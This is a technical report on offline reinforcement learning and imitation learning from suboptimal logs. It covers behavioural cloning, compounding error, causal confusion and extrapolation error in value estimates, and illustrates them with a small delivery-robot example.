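# Learning to act from logged behaviour: what offline reinforcement learning and imitation can and cannot extract from large, unlabelled, suboptimal data

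## Fixed logs, policies and rewards: the terms of the problem

Offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning are machine-learning methods that build a decision-making agent from a record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment histories, a car fleet's driving logs, or the movements of a robot arm that a person steered by remote control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In the offline setting, a person or another system has already taken the actions, and the agent can learn only from the record. In most large records, nobody selected the behaviour for quality or wrote down its purpose.

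Neither imitation nor offline reinforcement learning is new. Researchers were applying imitation to autonomous driving by 1989. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) date the surge of interest in offline reinforcement learning to late 2018, when Fujimoto and colleagues published the batch-constrained Q-learning algorithm.

### States, actions, rewards and values

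Consider a delivery robot whose entire log consists of two trips.

| Trip | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dock A | drive to the Junction | 0 | Junction |
| 1 | Junction | take the Store room exit | 0 | Store room |
| 2 | Dock B | drive to the Junction | 0 | Junction |
| 2 | Junction | take the Customer exit | 1 | Customer |

The Junction has a third exit, a ramp, which neither trip used. The ramp is closed, but nothing in the log shows this.

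A state s describes the agent's situation, an action a is what the agent does there, and a reward r is a number that scores the result. Each row of the table is a transition, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and, where present, rewards from a whole trip. The usual formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so once the robot is at the Junction, the dock it came from doesn't affect where a given action takes it.

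A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy of whoever or whatever drove the robot on its recorded trips is called the behaviour policy, and it may well be a mixture of several drivers' habits.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discounted return of a trajectory is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1; for the delivery robot it is 0.9. The horizon is the number of decision steps over which the agent must track consequences. It is two for the delivery robot. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, a collection of simulated test problems, include a maze with routes that take a humanoid robot up to 3,000 steps.

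The aim of reinforcement learning is a policy with the highest expected return when that policy itself chooses the actions. To find one, many algorithms estimate how good a situation is. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

The Q-function asks for slightly more detail. It is the expected return of taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

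Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

With an accurate Q-function for the best policy in hand, choosing well is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest Q.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the effect of the discount γ with a corridor that has three positions and an exit at each end. Only the lower exit pays a reward of 1. If γ is 0, only the last step through that exit has any value, because the agent ignores everything beyond the next reward. If γ is 1, every action is worth 1, because the agent can always reach the exit eventually, so the values don't help it choose between actions. If γ is 0.9, the shorter route is worth more.

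The log does not list values, so the agent has to learn them. Temporal-difference learning does this from single transitions, without waiting for a trip to finish:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and η is a learning rate. The update moves the old estimate towards a target, r + γV(s′), which combines an observed reward with the estimate's own value for the next state. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, applies the same idea to actions and assumes that the agent will choose the best-looking one next:

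Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. In Murphy's corridor, after one episode only the last step before the exit has a value, 1. After the second episode the step before it has 0.9, and after the third the step before that has 0.81. The reward's influence spreads backwards through the estimates.

The Q-learning update does not depend on who chose the action. As Murphy points out, the data can come from any source, including the logs of an existing system that never used reinforcement learning. But Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data include every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible in a fixed log. The delivery robot's log, for example, has no visits to the ramp, and further computation cannot add any.

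### Copying the log, or learning from its rewards

The simplest use of a log is to copy it. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning that predicts the logged action from the logged state, typically by minimising

−Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over all recorded pairs. A classifier that learns to name the animal in a photograph works on the same principle, with the state in place of the photograph and the action in place of the name. Rewards play no part. Cloning therefore suits a log that an expert produced, and Murphy files it under imitation learning for that reason.

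Offline reinforcement learning keeps the more ambitious goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as learning the best policy possible from a static set of transitions, with no further interaction with the environment. Success still means a high return when the finished policy acts, so the agent must usually depart from the logged behaviour to beat it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places the available methods on a line from exact copying to unrestricted reward maximisation, and treats a method's position on that line as its critical design decision. Copying and maximising reward coincide when the behaviour policy was already the best one, because an agent can then do no better than copy it.

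In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed before training begins, and the policy is run in the environment only after training ends. An online agent instead collects new data with its latest policy after every update. An off-policy agent also reuses old data from a buffer, but it typically keeps adding to the buffer as it learns.

Levine and colleagues note that an off-policy method such as ordinary Q-learning can be run offline simply by filling its buffer with the log and collecting no new samples. The results are often poor. Prudencio and colleagues explain that the designers of off-policy methods assumed further interaction would correct an agent's mistakes. Without that correction, the agent is prone to extrapolation error, which *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) traces to value estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data.

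Many older papers call offline reinforcement learning "batch reinforcement learning". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the phrase because it can also refer to methods that collect data in successive batches.

### Three things a log may lack

Researchers often call a dataset "unlabelled" without saying which label is missing. At least three kinds of label can be missing, and the remedies have little in common.

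Without its reward column, the delivery robot's table would still show where the robot went and what it did, but not which trip succeeded. Park and colleagues use "unlabelled" in this sense. Their 85 datasets contain states and actions but no rewards, and the agent must learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible.

A log may also lack a description of the task or goal. If the robot's owner had thrown away the order slips, nobody would know whether the driver on the first trip was heading for the Store room or had lost the way to the Customer. Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021) deliberately left this gap in the dataset they built for *CALVIN*. The dataset holds about 24 hours of a person steering a simulated robot arm, some 2.4 million steps, and only 1% of it carries a written instruction such as "open the drawer". They labelled so little to mimic real projects, where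 people could not feasibly annotate everything a robot has done.

Finally, the actions may be missing from the data. A ceiling camera would show the delivery robot crossing the Junction but would not record the commands to its wheels. Most video of human activity also lacks a record of the actions. Ego4D, for instance, is a public archive of thousands of hours of first-person footage from cameras that people wore during their daily routines, and it contains no motor commands that a robot could copy. Plain behavioural cloning cannot be used on such data because it trains a policy to predict recorded actions.

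### Where suboptimal behaviour comes from

Suboptimal data are logged behaviour that does not maximise the reward on which the agent will be judged. Whether behaviour is suboptimal therefore depends on that reward. The trip to the Store room is a failure if the reward is for deliveries to customers, but a good trip if the next job is restocking. Suboptimal behaviour has several causes, which leave different traces in a log.

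A noisy expert is a policy that can do the task but executes it imperfectly. Park and colleagues used one to collect a group of their maze datasets, in which it travels repeatedly between randomly chosen goals. For their robot-arm tasks, they also supply versions in which they added random noise to a competent script's actions. Such errors are easy to study because the experimenter sets their size.

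In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 300 demonstrations per task, 50 from each of six people. They graded two operators as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". The weaker operators took longer to finish. People differ in strategy as well as skill, and their choices can depend on their previous actions or the control device they are using, so the current state alone does not explain the action. A script with added noise is therefore a doubtful substitute for an unskilled human operator.

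People recording play data have no assigned task, so they can't fail at one. For their dataset, Mees and colleagues asked three untrained people to put on a virtual-reality headset and explore, with the only guideline being not to drop objects from the table. The participants opened drawers, moved blocks and flipped switches as they pleased. The recordings show many ways of doing the same thing, including second attempts after a slip, which polished demonstrations tend to leave out. Actions that require another action first appear less often.

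Data can also be collected by random exploration, with no human intention guiding it. In the "explore" datasets of Park and colleagues, a simulated robot receives a new random direction every ten steps, with heavy noise in its movements. The behaviour is very poor but covers much of the maze, and such a log may contain more of what an agent needs than a flawless record of one route. *R900* (2025) applies the idea to physical robots, with over 750 hours of robot-collected data and two-layer stacking as the target task.

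The last source is the robot's own failed attempts, which accumulate whenever anyone tests a policy. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released the complete record of one such test, with 600 human demonstrations and 3,118 attempts by seven learned policies at 12 tabletop tasks. The policies had all learned each task from the same 50 demonstrations, yet they failed in 73% of the attempts. Failures can be similarly common in simulation, where *LEAF* (2026) provides 2,260 failed trajectories and 1,043 successful ones. The datasets can also be far larger. For its biggest experiment, *Q-Transformer* (2023) combined about 115,000 successful trials with 185,000 failed autonomous episodes from 13 robots.

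### Why anyone would want such data

One reason to learn from existing records is that exploring to collect new data is often too dangerous or expensive. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a hospital that cannot run new experiments on past patients, a car company that cannot put an unsafe controller back on the road to collect better data, and a recommendation service that cannot keep showing people bad recommendations. Levine and colleagues add the case of a sales chatbot, which would need to talk to many live customers before it became any good, while human staff already have such conversations every day.

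Safety is less of a concern in robotics, because a robot arm can practise in a laboratory without hurting anyone. The main argument for offline learning there is scale. An agent that discards its experience after each change of policy must collect everything again, and a skill that must work in thousands of different kitchens needs far more experience than one laboratory can supply. Image recognition and language modelling advanced by training on very large datasets, and Levine and colleagues hope that offline learning will let decision-making advance in the same way.

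Careful expert demonstrations are too scarce for that purpose. Park and colleagues observe that diverse, suboptimal data cost much less to collect, and every evaluation produces failures without extra collection effort. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that robotics groups still frequently discard failed and suboptimal trajectories or label them only coarsely. Labelling them takes human effort. An operator had to judge each of the 3,118 attempts that Selvaraj and colleagues published as a success, a failure or something in between.

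An agent that copies a large, uncurated log reproduces whatever the log contains, including mistakes. An agent that learns from rewards may do better than the log, but it has to judge actions and routes that nobody tried, and the log sometimes lacks rewards. Sergey Levine has argued that learning to act from such data also teaches an agent about the world in a form it can use on new tasks. The rest of this report covers how much an agent can learn from a log like this, whether the evidence supports Levine's claim, and what an agent can still learn only by acting for itself.

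## What an agent gains by copying the log

Some skills are easier to demonstrate than to score. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. A person can show this in seconds but would struggle to express it as a reward. An agent can learn such a skill through behavioural cloning because the method needs no reward.

Cloning minimises −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over the recorded pairs. Suppose a state occurs N times in the log, and the drivers took action a on n(a) of those occasions. The state then contributes

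−Σ n(a) log π(a | s)

to the total, where the sum runs over the actions. This is smallest when π(a | s) = n(a)/N. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the copy takes each action exactly as often as the drivers did, and so reproduces the behaviour policy.

The delivery robot's log contains one turn towards the Store room and one towards the Customer, so the clone turns towards the Customer half the time. From Dock A it drives to the Junction for no reward, then has an even chance of a reward of 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9. Its value from Dock A is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the average return of the two recorded trips. The clone also never takes the closed ramp, because no driver ever took it.

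### Small mistakes over a long task

In practice, a policy never copies the log exactly, and each mistake changes the next state. The new state may be one that the log hardly covers, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. It does not arise in image classification, where mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad it can get. Let H be the horizon, let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the clone's average rate of disagreement with the expert in the states that the expert visits. Until their first disagreement, the clone and the expert pass through the same states. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. In the worst case the clone earns nothing from then on, which costs at most H. Adding up over all the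 steps gives

lost reward ≤ Σ εₜH = εH²

At one error per 1,000 steps, isolated mistakes in a 100-step task would lose the agent a tenth of one step's reward on average. The bound allows a loss of ten steps' reward, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the loss does grow with the square of the horizon on some problems.

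In a racing game whose track floats in space, an agent trained to copy a person's steering kept falling off the edge. More laps from the same driver did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and the agent learned little from them about recovering from its own mistakes.

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The current policy drives, the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reaches, and these new pairs are added to the dataset for the next round of training. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. In theory, the lost reward falls to roughly uεH, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learned policies visit and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small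 and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. If a single wrong action can ruin the task, u may be as large as H, and the advantage disappears.

DAgger is still a standard remedy, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). But it needs an expert available during training, which a fixed log doesn't provide.

### When the length of the task matters less

The H² bound long served as the main theoretical argument that copying from a log is inherently worse than asking an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is smaller than that. For cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, they proved that

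J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8Rₘₐₓ log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. J is the expected total reward, Rₘₐₓ is the most that one trajectory can earn, n is the number of expert trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon does not appear.

The older argument multiplies the number of wrong steps by H to allow for their consequences. Foster and colleagues instead measure how often the clone and the expert would disagree anywhere in a trajectory. This frequency is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because they act identically until they first disagree. A trajectory with a disagreement loses at most Rₘₐₓ in reward, however many mistakes follow. Minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole trajectories, so it controls this frequency directly.

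The result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the learner's set of policies includes the expert's. It also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, since a separate policy for each step would make log |Π| grow with H. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If it can grow by 1 with every step, Rₘₐₓ equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair. Under the same assumptions, no method that queries the expert can do better across all sets of policies.

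A large uncurated log often breaks the first assumption, because several drivers with different habits look like one driver who acts at random. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert acts at random and every step carries a reward, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They cloned a simulated walking figure and an Atari player over horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and the gap between clone and expert did not widen with the horizon. However, they gave each clone the same network architecture as its expert, so the learner could always represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) removed that guarantee by cloning experts that had more information than the learner. The losses then depended strongly on the horizon, though less so with DAgger. According to the paper, errors may compound mainly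 because the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, and less because data is scarce.

Continuous actions make imitation harder still. A learner can match a chess move exactly, but its estimate of a steering angle will always be slightly off, and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues requires exact matches. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the loss can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the system damps disturbances. In their construction, two different systems fit the demonstrations, and a learner that imitates the expert well must destabilise one of them. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning if it learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth, simple policy. In a simulation of this worst case, every learned policy eventually did worse than applying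 no control.

The cloned walker also had continuous actions and showed no such growth, so the worst case is not the usual one. Simchowitz and colleagues found two ways to avoid it. The first is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes part of the benefit to predicting actions from older states, since a policy that acts on delayed observations reduces compounding errors just as much. The second way is to train on expert data that spread out around the usual path. A log in which the expert sometimes strays from that path can therefore be easier to copy safely than a flawless one, if it also records how the expert recovered.

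### Can a copy beat its demonstrators?

An agent that exactly copies a pool of demonstrators cannot earn a higher expected reward than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* for a pool in which every demonstrator is equally likely to act in each situation. The agent's action probabilities are then the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest.

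But the copy can favour common actions more strongly than the players did. A setting called temperature controls this. At temperature 1 the model samples actions at the frequencies it learned, and close to 0 it almost always picks the most common one, which works as a majority vote among the players. If they blunder at different moments, most of them avoid any given blunder, so at low temperature the model avoids it too.

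Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on public records of human chess games. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a cap, and it received the moves and results as text, without the ratings, the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The improvement came from a minority of positions. For the model capped at 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

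The model trained on games with a rating cap of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too uniform. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, while the errors of a 1500 player are less random. They found less variety of moves in the games with the higher cap, but could measure this only in positions that recur often, which excludes most of the middle game.

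Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, controlled the errors by creating 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. Only about 20 experts knew any given fact, but the correct answer was usually still the most common one because the others' false beliefs were scattered among many alternatives. When the model sampled its answers at temperature 1 instead, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

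If the experts share a misconception, their wrong votes go to the same answer and the method fails. The model can still do well if people say more about what they know than about what they don't, because better-informed people then supply more of the examples on each subject. A robot log has this property if skilled operators handle most of the difficult jobs, but they may not.

On the delivery robot's log, the vote at the Junction is tied, so one more trip to the Customer or the Store room would decide whether the low-temperature copy always delivers or never does. The vote selects the most common action, whether or not it earns a reward. It also works only when the model chooses between distinct actions instead of averaging them. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts the average steering angle will steer the car into the obstacle.

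### Keeping only the good trips

When the log includes rewards, the simplest way to use them is filtered cloning, which ranks the trajectories by return, discards those below a cut-off and clones the rest. It would keep only the second trip from the delivery robot's log. At the Junction, the clone would then always turn towards the Customer, and its value from Dock B would rise from 0.45 to 0.9.

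But the filtered data no longer include Dock A, so the clone has no example of what to do there. The discarded trip made the right move from Dock A and went wrong only at the Junction. In larger logs, this filtering can waste a lot of useful data. Keeping only successes would discard about 2,300 of the robot attempts that Selvaraj and colleagues recorded, including every good grasp that came before a later slip.

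Weighted cloning keeps all the trajectories but counts the better ones more heavily, by minimising

−Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A common choice of weight is wᵢ = exp(R/β), where R is the return of the trajectory that contains the pair and β sets how selective the method is. With β = 0.3, the delivery robot's first trip has a weight of 1 and its second about 20. The clone takes the Customer exit 95% of the time, and its value from Dock A is 0.86. A very small β causes the same problem as the filter, because a few trajectories carry nearly all the weight, while a large β makes the method nearly the same as plain cloning.

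Both methods score every action in a trip by the trip's outcome. If a successful delivery included a pointless detour, the agent learns the detour too. When customers are often out, the outcome also depends on luck, so the filter can discard a good route and keep a bad one. Weighting each action by its own estimated value would credit actions more accurately, but the agent would first have to learn a Q-function from the log. Return conditioning, covered later in the report, keeps every trajectory and gives the policy the desired return as an extra input.

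### Cues that accompany the action

More data will eventually reduce ordinary prediction error, but it may not help a clone that predicts the expert's actions from the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recorded drives, but on the road the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone does not brake for a pedestrian. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives well.

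Causal confusion is a failure that can arise when the clone's input contains a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Held-out recordings do not expose the problem, because the cue does no harm while the expert is in control. It becomes harmful when the clone's own actions start to determine the cue and the association breaks. Such cues often come from records of the recent past, because experts tend to repeat their previous action.

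To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games. Every clone reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. The clones with the extra information nevertheless needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never managed it. In the game Pong, the clone with the extra cue predicted the expert better and played worse. They also point to driving results by Wang and colleagues, from a realistic video game:

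| Input to the clone | Prediction error on recorded drives (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues propose experimenting to find out which cues matter. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. This took tens of episodes on the simple control tasks, but it requires the agent to act or consult an expert. An offline fix is possible if the designer already knows which cue is misleading. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) provides one for cases where that cue is the previous action, with no access to the environment during training.

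Recent work has not found a general solution. In a simulated maze from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot has a compass that the wind disturbs. Clones that use the compass steer into walls when the wind changes, while the paper's causal methods exclude the compass and learn to navigate from position and joint movements. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the clone towards the relevant parts of an image with records of where a person was looking. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or costly expert queries, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. The paper also describes a network component that can reproduce its training target by copying one of its inputs. More data will not remove this shortcut, because copying solves the imitation problem exactly.

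Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. The same paper mentions earlier work that rejects causal confusion as the explanation and attributes the problem to a shift in the data caused by feedback from the policy's own actions. Either way, the practical difficulty is that low error on the log does not show that the clone has learned why the expert acted.

### What the demonstrator knew

Sometimes the log omits the cause of the expert's action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log records only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every opened box it records contains a prize.

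A model of this log predicts the expert correctly. It assigns each box a probability of ½ before the expert moves, and predicts a prize with certainty once the expert has chosen. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as the expert's. The correct probability of a prize is ½, since a random choice carries no information about where the prize is.

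The error compounds over many steps. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert who faces five slot machines and knows which is best. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. Suppose a copy that doesn't know which machine is best tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is best to a third of their previous value. But the copy also counts its own choice as an expert's choice, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double after a loss. In two of the three published 20-round runs, the copy settled mostly on a wrong machine. When the researchers made the copy treat only the payouts as evidence, all three runs moved towards the best machine.

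This problem arises only when the demonstrator acted on information missing from the log, the copy uses its own past actions to decide what to do next, and its observations do not soon reveal the missing information. If the delivery drivers were following order slips that the log omits, a copy with a memory might turn towards the Store room by chance and then continue as though the order had been for that room. A parcel label that the robot could read would prevent this mistake.

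Collecting more trips of the same kind would not remove the error. Ortega and colleagues show that it remains even if the log contains every possible sequence of actions and observations, because the hidden fact influenced which sequences the expert produced. Their training method lets the copy act while an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the right action at each step. The method resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes less useful as the copy's predictions improve, whereas here even a copy that predicts the log perfectly needs the expert's corrections. Learning the right policy from recordings alone requires assumptions about what the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues described it as an open problem in 2021.

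Later work has made some of those assumptions explicit. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden facts that the expert could see from noise that affected both states and actions without the expert's knowledge. A good copy should recover the facts and ignore the noise. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* shows that a trajectory's history can help recover the facts, because earlier events reflect what the expert knew. But once the copy is in control, its own past actions don't reflect that knowledge, so it has to rely on what it observes.

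## Why value estimates go wrong for actions the log does not contain

A clone of the delivery drivers never takes the ramp at the Junction, so it never needs to know what the ramp is worth. Q-learning does need to know. For the drive from Dock A to the Junction, it moves the old estimate towards

0 + 0.9 × max[Q(Junction, Store room), Q(Junction, Customer), Q(Junction, ramp)]

and the log has no row from which to learn the value of the ramp.

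The gap is harmless if the agent keeps its estimates in a table that starts at zero. It learns 0 for the Store room exit and 1 for the Customer exit, the ramp stays at 0, and Dock A gets the correct value, 0.9. But most real problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses a neural network. The network's estimates all share the same parameters, so it produces a value for every action, including actions missing from its training data.

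Suppose the network values the ramp at 1.3. The ramp now has the highest value, so the update gives Dock A a value of 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, although no trip from there can earn more than 0.9. When the robot follows these values, it drives to the closed ramp and earns nothing, while the clone earns 0.45 on average. The mistake doesn't show up in the training error, which is zero because these values satisfy the Q-learning update exactly on all four rows of the log.

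Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) show in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that tabular Q-learning on a fixed log finds the best policy for an altered problem, in which every unlogged action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. Starting the ramp's value at 1.3 therefore has the same effect as a real reward of 1.3 at the ramp.

An online agent with the same wrong estimate would soon correct it by trying the ramp, finding it closed and receiving 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single attempt would lower the estimate from 1.3 to 0.65, and the Customer exit would look best again. Overestimates can even be useful online, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, because they lead the agent to explore places it knows little about. An offline agent cannot try the ramp, so it never receives the reward that would correct its estimate.

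An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value also tends to pick the most overestimated one, even when the errors average zero. Suppose a state has ten unlogged actions, each truly worth 0.5, and the network's error on each is independently +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. The highest estimate is then 0.7 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand cases. Levine and colleagues therefore list maximisation as a separate cause of distribution shift, alongside the new states that a changed policy visits.

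### Errors with other causes

Extrapolation error is easy to confuse with ordinary sampling error. Suppose customers are at home for only half of all deliveries. The one delivery in the log succeeded, so the agent values the Customer exit at 1 instead of 0.5. This is sampling error, and a hundred more recorded deliveries would typically bring the estimate to within about 0.05 of the truth. The agent's error about the ramp is extrapolation error, which more trips by the same drivers would not correct because they never take the ramp.

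Overfitting is a different problem. A network overfits when it memorises chance details in its training rows and then predicts other rows from the same source badly. Engineers can detect this by testing the network on rows held back from the log, but that test cannot expose the error at the ramp because the held-back rows come from the same drivers.

A trained policy may also reach states that the log hardly covers, as the racing kart did when it drifted towards the edge of its track. This happens only once the policy is running, whereas extrapolation error corrupts the value estimates during training. Extrapolation error can also lead to this drift, because a robot that chooses actions with inflated values often ends up in unfamiliar states.

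Fujimoto and colleagues use "extrapolation error" more broadly, for errors that arise when the current policy's states and actions differ from those in the log. These errors include the bias from seeing too few outcomes of a random transition. They also include errors from training mostly on common rows, which can leave the network inaccurate on the rare actions that the new policy prefers.

### The same data with and without control

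Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to measure how much damage the problem does. They trained agents offline on three logs with DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. They then compared each agent's value estimates with the returns it earned when run.

| Log | How the researchers collected it | Result for the offline agent |
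|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent experienced during a million training steps with heavy random noise in its actions | Much worse than the agent that collected the data; highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | Everything an agent experienced while learning, with the offline agent training on the same data at the same time | Worse in every trial; diverging estimates, while those of the agent in control stayed stable |
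| Imitation | A million transitions from a trained expert | Failed to learn; estimates diverged rapidly |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, and differed only in which one chose the actions. When the agent in control overvalued an action, it tried that action and the result went into the data. The offline agent could not try the actions it overvalued, so its mistakes added no such results.

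The expert log contains almost no bad actions, so the agent cannot learn from it that they are bad. The offline agent soon began choosing actions that its network overvalued and that the expert would not have taken. Behavioural cloning, which never compares actions by value, did best of all the methods on this log.

A flaw in DDPG could have produced the same results, so Fujimoto and colleagues also tested an algorithm that considers only actions similar to those in the log. Its value estimates remained stable, and it matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task. This supports their diagnosis, but the algorithm also combined the estimates of two value networks more cautiously, so the restriction on actions may not fully explain the improvement.

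The problem also occurs when actions are discrete. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared existing algorithms on Atari games, where the agent chooses from a few buttons, using logs from a single behaviour policy. The algorithms did worse than both that policy and an ordinary online agent, and those with stable value estimates performed best.

Standard algorithms do not always fail offline, and their success seems to depend heavily on what the log contains. Levine and colleagues say that these algorithms work reasonably well on some datasets, and that a Q-learning system called QT-Opt learned effective robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts. Further practice still improved it considerably.

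### Measuring coverage

Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact condition for small problems in which each action always has the same result. The log determines a policy's value without error, whatever the rewards, if and only if, in every state the policy visits, the log records the actions the policy takes there. One example of each of these state-action pairs is enough. When outcomes are random, the agent needs many examples, and it matters how often the log includes each outcome.

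The coverage coefficient C* measures this. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, take it from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) and define it as the smallest number for which

d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C*

holds for every state and action. Here d* is the share of its time that the optimal policy spends on a state-action pair, and μ is that pair's share of the data. In their definition, later visits count for less because of the discount. The calculation below leaves the discount out and assumes that the delivery robot starts equally often from each dock.

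| State and action | Share of the optimal policy's steps | Share of the log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock A, drive to the Junction | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Dock B, drive to the Junction | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Junction, Customer exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Junction, Store room exit | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The largest ratio is 2, so C* = 2. If only one trip in a hundred had gone to the Customer, that exit would make up 1/200 of the rows and C* would be 100. If no trip had gone there, C* would not be finite. Data from the optimal policy give C* = 1 if the conditions stay the same. But if the deployed robot always started from Dock B, a log of perfect trips split evenly between the docks would have a C* of 2.

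The ramp does not affect C* because the optimal policy never takes it, so Q-learning could fail on a log with a C* of only 2. A low C* means that the log covers one good policy well. To benefit from that coverage, an algorithm must also avoid favouring actions outside the log, and the next section explains how.

Many older guarantees avoid the difficulty by requiring the log to cover every policy. They measure this coverage with the concentrability coefficient. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the highest probability that any policy reaches that state and takes that action at any one step, divided by the pair's share of the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. It is infinite for the delivery log, because some policy always takes the ramp and the log has no row for it. Adding a trip from Dock A to the ramp would give the log six rows. A policy can make any exit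 from the Junction certain, and each exit would fill one row in six, so the coefficient would be 6. The extra trip would also correct the value of 1.3. But in a hospital, covering every policy would mean recording many bad treatments.

### When the right formula and good coverage are not enough

In supervised learning, an agent can usually learn from a modest amount of data if its model can represent the right answer and each input varies enough in the data. Several lower bounds on the amount of data needed show that these conditions do not suffice for learning values offline, whatever the algorithm.

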